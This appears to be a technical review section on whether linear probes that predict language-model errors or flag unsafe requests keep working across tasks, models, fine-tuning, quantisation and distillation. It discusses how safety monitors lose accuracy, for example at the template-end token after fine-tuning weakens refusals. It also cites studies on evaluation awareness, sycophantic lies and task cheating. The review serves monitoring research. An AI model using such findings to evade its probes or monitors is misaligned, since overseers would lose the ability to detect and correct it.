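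How well a probe transfers between tasks may also depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained linear probes on one of three datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA and a new set of factual questions) and tested them on the others. Llama-3.2-3B's probes were 18.9 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome on their own datasets and 15.2 points more accurate on the others, so they kept about 81% of their margin. Transferred probes for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse on average than the constant guess.

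Kazei's proposed explanation is that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong, a step the reports on the other two models don't describe. No experiment has yet varied that training within a single model family. Refusals count as failures here, and Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so its probes might mainly detect upcoming refusals. When Kazei removed the refusals, the probes kept about 83% of their advantage over predictions from the question text, but that check used probes tested on the dataset they were trained on.

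The results for Gemma and Qwen don't establish that these models lack a shared signal, because a probe's margin over a constant guess depends on the share of failures in the dataset, as with the error rates of defect predictors. A probe that is right 75% of the time beats a constant guess by 25 points when half the answers are wrong, but falls 10 points short of it when 85% are wrong.

Bhandari and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. They moved probes for the same Gemma model from TriviaQA to PopQA, the target on which Kazei's Gemma probes did worst. Their neural network had an AUC of 0.65 on PopQA, while their best linear probe reached only 0.56. Gemma may therefore have a shared signal that a linear probe mostly misses, or one that can be read only after the model has written its answer.

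## Does a predictor read the model, or only how hard the question is?

Suppose a model gets most history questions wrong, and a probe learns this from the training data. The probe will then predict an error on a question about Abraham Lincoln, even if the model can answer it correctly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) uses this example and calls such a predictor aware of the question but not of the model.

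A predictor of general question difficulty should transfer to any model that tends to fail the same questions, but it will miss failures specific to one model. A predictor that relies on what one model has learned could catch those failures, but there is less reason to expect it to work on a model with different gaps. Good transfer between two models may therefore mean that the predictor mostly measures question difficulty and captures little that is specific to either model.

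### How well one model's results predict another's

Models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

The models agree on 80 questions. Someone who has never seen A can predict its results by copying B's and will be right 80% of the time. As a failure predictor, copying B has a recall of 75%, a false-positive rate of 17% and an AUC of 0.79. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, it is wrong every time, and its AUC is 0.

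These numbers are realistic. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. This agreement helps a probe trained on B's activations predict A's errors, because whatever in those activations indicates that B will succeed usually indicates that A will too. So even if A's and B's activations predict A's errors equally well, A's may still contain information that B's lack.

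### A model's own probe against an outsider's

Ashuach and colleagues treat a model's activations as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part holds what any model could get from the question, such as its topic. The private part holds facts about this model's own processing, such as whether it has recalled the answer. They call private information that predicts correctness "privileged knowledge". They look for the private part by comparing probes, because no procedure separates the two parts directly.

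The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, several probes were trained to predict whether it answered correctly. One probe used the model's own activations at the end of the question, and the others used the activations of the other two models and of a text-embedding model.

On the full test sets, only Gemma's own probe had a reliable advantage, and only on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' factual errors, so Gemma's advantage looks more like a generally better representation of the question than self-knowledge.

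They then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models had opposite results. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could have learned to invert the other model's signal. The table gives the AUC of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The outside sources here include a larger model, Qwen-3-32B.

| Model whose errors are predicted | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
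|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

Seven of the nine factual differences are statistically significant, and all nine were significant before the larger model was added. There is no advantage for mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, the outside probes did clearly better at the best layer, by 0.09 to 0.15, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of these problems.

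Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This isn't five points of AUC but a share of the distance left to a perfect score:

(own AUC − outside AUC) / (1 − outside AUC)

Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of the distance from the outside AUC to 1, which implies an outside AUC of about 0.50 and an own AUC of about 0.53. Its own probe has an AUC of about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA test set. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging raises the factual advantage to between 0.03 and 0.08, but even then no model's own probe gets above about 0.59. These models seem to have some private information about their factual errors, but a linear probe recovers little of it.

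The factual advantage is near zero in the early layers and starts to grow around the tenth to fifteenth layer. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because each model retrieves facts from its own memory, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which is available to every model. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by intervening on the activations.

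The disagreement test also exaggerates how much a user would lose by relying on an outside probe. Insofar as such a probe picks up the outside model's own chances of success, this helps it on questions where the models agree and hurts it on every question where they disagree, but the test includes only the disagreements. A deployed predictor has to score all the questions, because nobody knows where two models will disagree until both have answered.

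### One predictor for eight models

If most of the signal is shared across models, records from several models should help predict the errors of each. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with a predictor that uses text instead of activations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to estimate the probability that a model's response is correct, given the model's name, the question and the response. They trained one version on eight models' graded answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and for comparison trained a separate predictor on each model's answers alone.

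| Test | General predictor: AUC, calibration error | Predictor trained on the target: AUC, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The eight models, on MMLU (average) | 0.866, 0.024 | 0.825, 0.026 |
| Phi-3-mini, absent from the training data | 0.876, 0.017 | 0.853, 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B, absent from the training data | 0.877, 0.029 | 0.876, 0.022 |
| TriviaQA, after training on MMLU only | 0.896, 0.105 | 0.895, 0.023 |
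| The same, recalibrated on 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.896, 0.031 | – |

The general predictor had a higher AUC than the specially trained predictors for all eight models, and it did at least as well as a specially trained predictor on two models that were not in its training data. Some of this advantage may come from its training set, which had eight times as many graded answers as each specially trained predictor's.

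Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that correctness prediction transfers better across models than across datasets is true of calibration but not of ranking. On TriviaQA, the general predictor ranked the answers as well as the predictor trained on that dataset, and only its probabilities were off. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing the order, cut the calibration error by more than two-thirds.

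The predictor seems to need little information about the model it is predicting. In a version given only the question and the chosen letter, removing the model's name lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.847. A predictor given the answer can also judge whether it is right. When given the response, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's errors with an AUC of 0.875, while Llama predicted its own with 0.788. Qwen is the stronger model on this exam, so it probably recognises more of Llama's mistakes. When given only the question, they had almost equal AUCs of 0.753 and 0.747.

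The same caution applies to probes that read activations after the model has answered. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a baseline using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat such probes in the usual setting.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Across all questions, both find no consistent advantage for a model predicting its own errors. Xiao and colleagues did not test questions on which models disagree, so their results can't rule out the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found there on factual questions. That advantage is too small to undermine the case for a shared predictor if the goal is good average performance, but it matters more to someone who wants to catch errors that only one model makes.

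Larger models show the same pattern. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) used activations from six open models to predict the errors of eleven others, including closed ones such as GPT-5. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B worked best for every target, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.91. In some of their tests, another model's activations predicted a target's errors better than the target's own did.

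But their questions came from ten benchmarks, so recognising the benchmark could account for part of the AUC. In a separate test on nine models, they left one very hard exam out of the training data and tested on it alone. The average AUC on that exam was 0.64, compared with 0.88 on the full mixture. The best predictor based on the question's text reached only 0.55, so the activations contained useful information beyond the benchmark's identity.

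### Hard for people, hard for models, hard for one model

Difficulty can mean several things. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores estimated from school students' results. They trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict those scores and the other to predict how often the model would succeed. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true values, where 1 means an identical order. The text baseline uses only the words in the problem.

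| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, text baseline | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, text baseline | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to predict from the activations than whether the model will succeed, and much of it can be predicted from the question's wording. But at every level of reasoning, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did. As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45, because the model was now solving problems that students find hard.

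Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the success signal less accessible. The labels may be another cause, since the team estimated each GPT-OSS success rate from only five answers, and a model that is nearly always right provides few failures to train a predictor on. A signal that differs from difficulty for humans could still be shared across models, because other models may struggle with the same problems. The experiment did not try to predict one model's results from another's activations.

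How much models differ depends on the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared each of twelve model configurations with the average behaviour of the others on nine tests, and estimated what share of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. That share was about 0.04 for which exam subjects are hard, about 0.10 for cheating on tasks, and up to 0.97 for tests of whether an agent follows a policy. These figures are upper bounds and describe rates over groups of cases rather than single questions, but they suggest that a predictor of wrong answers is much more likely to transfer between models than a predictor of broken rules.

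Asking a model about itself doesn't reliably provide information specific to that model. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, a model's forecasts of its own behaviour had a correlation of 0.24 with what it did. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted its behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another family's model that had given the same answer. Explaining an answer already given may draw on information that isn't available when forecasting a rate.

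### Which task is hard, and which run will fail

An agent can attempt the same task many times, which allows a stricter test. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from the Django software project. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once. A predictor that never looks at the runs gives every run of the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the harder task 0.9.

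The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The other 18 pairs are ties, which count as half, because both runs come from the same task and have the same score. The AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

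In general, with w as the share of pairs that come from the same task,

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × between-task AUC

Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the larger collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models. Scoring each run by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task gave a pooled AUC of up to 0.945. A pooled AUC is therefore almost no help in judging whether a predictor can distinguish a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

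Linear probes trained on the activations of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B, had an average within-task AUC of 0.51 for each model. The activations were taken after one to ten turns of work on coding tasks. The Laguna data rule out an AUC above roughly 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

For Laguna, three measures of the run's length so far beat the best activation probe on pooled AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. Within tasks, they were also at chance. The nearest parallel in software is that ranking modules by size did as well as most published transfer methods. But a software team can use size to decide which module to inspect, whereas someone deciding whether to stop a run already knows the task, so its difficulty doesn't help distinguish this run from another run of the same task.

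Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, using 128 problems that one model had attempted 256 times each. A probe on the activations after four tokens had a pooled AUC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its average within-problem AUC was 0.496, about chance. The pooled AUC also fell to about 0.55 within 32 tokens, possibly because the activations carried less information about the question as the model wrote.

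There was some information about individual attempts in three of the 22 problems, where a separately trained probe reached 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those, the failing attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Bulut predicts that comparison with a question-only baseline would also weaken the results of probes that judge intermediate answers, like those in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, but has not tested this.

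The signal in agents' runs grows as a run proceeds. In runs by three Llama-3 models, the within-task AUC of a predictor based on visible behaviour rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The signal also seems stronger for weaker agents. Among 17 models, the within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, but the figures for individual models are noisy because each had only about 60 pairs of runs on average.

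This distinction matters for the early stopping that Ruan and colleagues tested with three small models. A probe that only recognised hard tasks would also save tokens while letting most successful runs finish, since runs on hard tasks mostly fail. But if that were all the probe did, one could skip those tasks before the first round. Their probe may do more, especially as their models were weak, and testing it on repeated attempts at the same tasks would show how much more.

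Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and found that stopping runs early was worthwhile only if the monitor's within-task AUC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

### Choosing a model or a task

A difficulty score is more useful for deciding where to spend computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues send each question to the model i with the highest value of

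p_i − λc_i

where p_i is the success probability from that model's own probe, c_i is its cost scaled to between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Take λ = 0.3, a cheap model with a cost of 0.1 and a strong one with a cost of 1. On an easy question, with success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the cheap model wins by 0.67 to 0.60. On a hard one, with 0.2 and 0.8, the strong model wins by 0.50 to 0.17.

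On the MATH benchmark, this matched the 92% accuracy of their strongest option, GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning, at 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched that option's 93.3% accuracy at about a third lower cost.

In the worked example, a single difficulty score would have made the same choices, because they only required separating easy questions from hard ones. Such a score fails when two models are equally good overall but get different questions wrong. Varshney and colleagues' results suggest that their router can handle some of these cases. The best of their eleven models answered 65.4% of questions correctly, while at least one of the eleven was right on 89.3%. Their router beat the best single model by 10.9 points, but a router that used only the question's text beat it by 8.3, so much of the benefit probably came from matching each kind of question to a model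 that is good at it. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that simple classifiers on one small model's activations could compete with more complex routers.

Predictors can also help choose which tasks an agent attempts. Across 500 coding tasks, Laguna's and Qwen's per-task success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ranked the tasks for Qwen by Laguna's success rate divided by Qwen's average token use. With two million tokens, Qwen solved 167 tasks in this order, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn and 173 when the ranking used its own true success rates. Some of the gain must come from knowing Qwen's token use, which the researchers took from its recorded runs. A team would not have those figures in advance.

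Even here, the questions one model finds hard are only a limited guide to what another will find hard. On another set of coding tasks, a scheduler for the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B started with success rates from the Llama-3 models. It solved 46 tasks, compared with 53 when it started with no prior information.

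## Does a probe keep working after its model is fine-tuned, compressed or replaced by a successor?

After someone has trained a probe on a language model, developers often compress the model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it for a customer, or release a successor. The probe is more likely to work on the new model than on an unrelated one, because the old and new models have much more in common. Even so, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, assume that each new model needs its own probe, which means collecting new labels every time.

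Two studies from 2026 tested this directly, and their results seem to conflict. Duan found that fine-tuning often made probes much worse, while Tsatsos found that probes worked almost as well on successors that had changed considerably.

### Compression did little harm, but fine-tuning did a lot

Duan tested twelve updates on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Five were forms of quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that they take fewer bits to store. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with about 65,000 for a 16-bit weight. The rounding is meant to keep the model's output the same.

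The other seven updates used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, the updated model uses

W + BA

where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together B and A contain about 115,000 numbers, compared with 12.8 million in W. Duan trained three of these additions, called adapters, for each model. One taught general instruction following, one taught safe refusals, and one taught the model to rewrite text without personal information. He tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

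Duan trained probes at six layers for each of his four monitors, with five probes per layer, each on a different subsample of the data. Some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 comparisons of a frozen probe's AUC before and after an update.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
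| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These percentages are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. Merging an adapter hardly changes what the model computes, so the two LoRA rows nearly repeat one experiment. The five probes at each layer share most of their training data, and all the results come from two models. Quantisation may also explain little of QLoRA's higher rate, because the QLoRA row covers a single adapter trained on safety data, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters with different training data.

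The type of monitor mattered about as much as the type of update. A drop of 0.05 also means different things at different starting points. Suppose a probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

By this formula, the separation d must shrink by about 33% to lower an AUC of 0.99 by 0.05, but only by 19% to lower an AUC of 0.85 by the same amount. The last column below applies the formula to Duan's median figures, so it is only a rough guide.

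| The probe detects | AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Truly unsafe requests, as opposed to unsafe-sounding ones | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

The probes for personal information lost the most, but the 0.05 threshold for a large drop exaggerates the difference. These rates also include the quantised models, which make up a third of the comparisons but account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. Among fine-tuned models, 82% to 86% of the comparisons for personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% to 12% for unsafe requests.

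Duan suggests that probes for personal information degrade because it is a narrow feature that fine-tuning displaces easily, and because some of his adapters directly changed how the models handle it. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, since these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC under each of the three updates he examined more closely, including updates aimed at safety.

### Did the signal move or fade?

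A frozen probe can get worse because the updated model no longer encodes the distinction, or because it encodes the distinction along a different direction. Training a new probe on the updated model can distinguish between these explanations. Duan did this in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In most cases, then, the model still encoded the distinction but along a different direction, which is also why he could often repair a probe without new labels.

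Recovery was less complete in another experiment. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model through reinforcement learning on coding problems. Their prompts pair each of several names with a task and later ask for one name's task, which the probe has to identify from the model's activations. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint ended at 79.2%, recovering only about half of the loss. It isn't clear how much of the signal had faded, because retrained probes showed no clear decline in another test in the same paper.

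### Probes that survived a change of model

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied a larger change. He trained probes on four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. The distilled model was made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

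The probes had to separate the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but asking how to kill a person is unsafe. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. In the table, the second number in each of the last two columns is the AUC of a native probe.

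| Base model | Base probe on the base model | On the distilled model: base probe, native probe | On the chat model: base probe, native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 0.881 | 0.872, 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 0.930 | 0.925, 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 0.923 | 0.926, 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 0.958 | 0.938, 0.948 |

The base probe's AUC rose in five of the eight cases and never fell by more than 0.011. Tsatsos also tested the probes on 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the largest fall was 0.015. His samples are small enough that a true loss of a few hundredths is possible, but none of his results resemble Duan's for fine-tuning.

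The transferred probes performed somewhat worse than native ones. They trailed by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest, and the gap reached about 0.06 on OR-Bench for two of the chat models. There, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.69 against the native probe's 0.75 for Llama, and 0.76 against 0.82 for Qwen2.5-14B. The transferred probes kept their original accuracy but did not benefit from safe and unsafe prompts becoming easier to tell apart in the successors.

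### What a rotation does to a frozen probe

The probes kept working even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had changed. Tsatsos computed the vector from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in each model and found an angle of 17° to 35° between the base model's vector and the successor's.

If the two classes form round clouds of the same size, the expected loss follows from the angle, as it did for probes moved between tasks. Suppose the class averages are d standard deviations apart and the old probe's direction is at an angle θ to the line between them. Along that direction, the spread is the same but the averages are only d cos θ standard deviations apart. With d = 2 and θ = 30°, the separation falls from 2 to 1.73 and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89.

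The real loss was smaller, and a two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. In an invented base model, the class averages differ by 2 along x and are equal along y, and both x and y have a spread of 1. The probe learns to use only x, and its AUC is 0.92. In each of the three successors below, the direction between the averages has rotated by 30°.

| Successor | Difference between averages (x, y) | Spread of y | AUC of frozen probe | AUC of native probe |
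|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old difference turns | (1.73, 1.00) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| A new difference appears along y | (2.00, 1.15) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| The same, but y is noisy | (2.00, 1.15) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The first successor matches the calculation above. The second has gained another way to tell the classes apart and kept the old one, so the frozen probe works as well as before but is no longer the best available. In the third, the new difference between the classes is along a noisy direction, so even a native probe gains little from it.

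Tsatsos's results look more like the second and third successors than the first. In all eight cases, the native probe on the successor had a higher AUC than the base probe had on the base model, while the transferred probe performed about as well as it had on the base model. Some evidence also supports the noisy case. Based on the angles, frozen probes should keep 82% to 86% of the native probe's separation on the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos's explanation is that a probe's score depends only on movement along its own weights, so a rotation into other directions doesn't affect it. The evidence for this is weak because each model's margin of error is wide, and the probes on two of the four chat models kept slightly less separation than their angles predict.

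The angle therefore predicted poorly how well a probe would transfer, as it did for probes moved between tasks. For the four largest rotations, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. Tsatsos also built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

### Why the two studies disagree

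Duan's and Tsatsos's results disagree much less when compared on the same prompts. Duan's most stable monitor, the one for truly unsafe requests, also used XSTest. Its AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 8% of cases and never ended below 0.70. The remaining disagreement is mainly about Duan's other three monitors, which Tsatsos didn't test.

The token position where a probe reads the activations also seems to matter. Chat models receive each request inside a template that ends with a few marker tokens signaling that the answer should begin. Duan's probes read the activations at the last of these tokens. Tsatsos used plain text without a template and averaged the activations over the last eight prompt tokens.

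Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the two positions in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in eight chat models, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data such as general instructions or school mathematics. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

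| Where the frozen probe reads | Separation kept where refusals held up | Separation kept where refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 101% | 103% |
| Last token of the template | 87% | 38% |

These figures are medians, but the AUC at the last token of the request was above 0.998 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, where a model predicts the first word of its answer, the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones. The AUC there had started at 1.000, so it was still at least 0.981.

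The same loss of separation would do more damage to a weaker probe. Duan's harmfulness probes started at an AUC of about 0.95. By the formula above, keeping 87% of the separation would lower that to 0.92, and keeping 38% would lower it to 0.73. Other properties also became harder to read at the end of the template. Cao and colleagues' frozen probe for whether a request was long or short kept 99% of its separation at the request but only 58% to 72% at the end of the template. If a probe for personal information started at an AUC of 0.85 and kept 72% of its separation, its AUC would fall to 0.77, which Duan would count as a large drop.

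The token position could therefore produce losses as large as those Duan found, although nobody has tested all four of his monitors at both positions. One of his own checks is consistent with this. In 12 comparisons, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030. Probes that read the request can still lose some separation, however. When Cao and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests from new sources, the probe at the request kept 84% of its separation in models whose refusals had weakened.

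In the models with weakened refusals, the signal moved but also partly faded at the end of the template. A probe retrained at that position reached 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the frozen probe. The signal was still intact at the request.

The choice of layer explains less. Duan found losses at most depths, and Tsatsos found no loss above 0.030 at any layer when he repeated his test with a simpler classifier. In Cao and colleagues' models, the loss at the end of the template began between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, so a probe at an early layer might avoid it, though that layer may also contain less of the signal.

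The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either, since distillation on 800,000 samples changes a model far more than a small adapter does. The content of the training may matter more. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes of their seven main models, while fine-tuning on medical exam questions weakened them in none. The frozen probes at the end of the template lost more separation in the models whose refusals had weakened. The starting models also differed, since Duan updated chat models that had already learned to refuse and Tsatsos started from base models.

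Reinforcement learning may or may not make a probe less accurate. Tsatsos tested four models trained from his base models by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to the originals, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, reinforcement learning lowered a frozen probe's accuracy by 15 points. How much a training run changed the activations is probably a better guide to whether a probe still works than the training method.

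### Truth carries over better than refusal

Some properties seem to change little between a base model and its successors. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell whether a statement is true, then applied them to a version fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to the finished chat model. On six topics, the transferred probes were between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes trained on the successors themselves. A transferred probe can be more accurate because every probe was tested on a topic missing from its training data, and the base model's activations may give a direction that generalises better.

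*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result for an older chat model, Llama-2-7B. A truthfulness probe was 69.2% accurate on the model it was trained on and 75.2% accurate on a fine-tuned version.

By contrast, the refusal direction transferred poorly from the base model to the chat model. Du and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in each model and added each one to the chat model's activations while it processed harmless requests. The chat model's own direction made it refuse all of them, the fine-tuned model's direction made it refuse 98%, and the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. This experiment changes the model's behaviour instead of predicting it, but it suggests that a probe trained on a base model will work poorly for behaviour that the model learns later.

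Most of the change in a probe's direction may happen during supervised fine-tuning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use in two sizes of OLMo-3, whose developers publish the model at each stage of training. The base model's direction was about 44° from the later ones in the smaller model and 34° in the larger. The directions after supervised fine-tuning and the two following stages were within 4° of one another. A probe trained after supervised fine-tuning might therefore keep working through the later stages, but Heidari and colleagues extracted a new direction at each stage and did not test a probe from one stage on a later one.

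An update can also change how widely a probe applies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on other forms of truthfulness could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. The probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but in the chat versions the AUC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. After an update, a general truth probe could therefore stop detecting sycophantic lies even if it still worked on ordinary factual statements.

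### Do probes for a model's own errors survive?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns input labels, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. There is very little evidence on behaviour labels, such as whether the model answers correctly. The main study on behaviour labels follows models through their initial training, and its good results come from a probe much more complex than a linear one.

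Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, used pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They had each checkpoint answer questions from six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, with up to eight attempts per question. They trained probes to predict the share of correct answers to each question from the model's internal state before it answered. They then tested probes from early checkpoints against the results of later ones, so the labels reflected changes in which questions the model failed.

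The table shows how well two kinds of probe transferred, measured by average AUC over the six benchmarks. One is a small neural network that takes in activations from many layers of the model. The other is a LoRA adapter trained to turn the model itself into a predictor.

| Training step of the source checkpoint | Small network: on the source, on the final checkpoint | LoRA probe: on the source, on the final checkpoint |
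|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.764, 0.751 | 0.674, 0.568 |
| 800,000 | 0.789, 0.773 | 0.676, 0.627 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.771, 0.778 | 0.674, 0.632 |

The small network from step 200,000 still had an AUC of 0.751 on the final checkpoint, only 0.027 below the network trained shortly before the end. The LoRA probe from the same step fell nearly to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that its adapter depends on the exact weights it was trained with, which keep changing. The small network also carried over between checkpoints of a second model, Apertus-8B, where a probe from an early checkpoint had an AUC of 0.743 on the final one, compared with 0.786 for a native probe.

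Linear probes did poorly even on the checkpoint they were trained on. At step 800,000 their average AUC was 0.581, and they were no better than guessing on the two mathematics benchmarks. The transfer tests didn't include linear probes, so the results provide little evidence about the type of probe that most of the other studies use.

The small network may also be responding more to question difficulty than to the state of the model. Liu and colleagues tested it on copies of OLMo-3 damaged by adding random noise to the weights. With the stronger noise, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the network predicted a fall from 0.52 to 0.46. It still ranked the questions nearly as well as before, with an AUC of 0.76 on the damaged model, but it missed most of the decline, as one would expect if it relied largely on question difficulty.

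It would help to settle this if probes were compared with a simple baseline that uses the old checkpoint's score on each question as the prediction for the new one. In software, the equivalent baseline, copying each file's label from the last release, was a strong competitor to trained predictors. Liu and colleagues compared their probes with the model's training loss and with linear probes, but neither comparison shows how much a probe adds to the old results. Scoring the probe separately on questions that the model had newly learned or forgotten would also show whether it follows the model as it changes.

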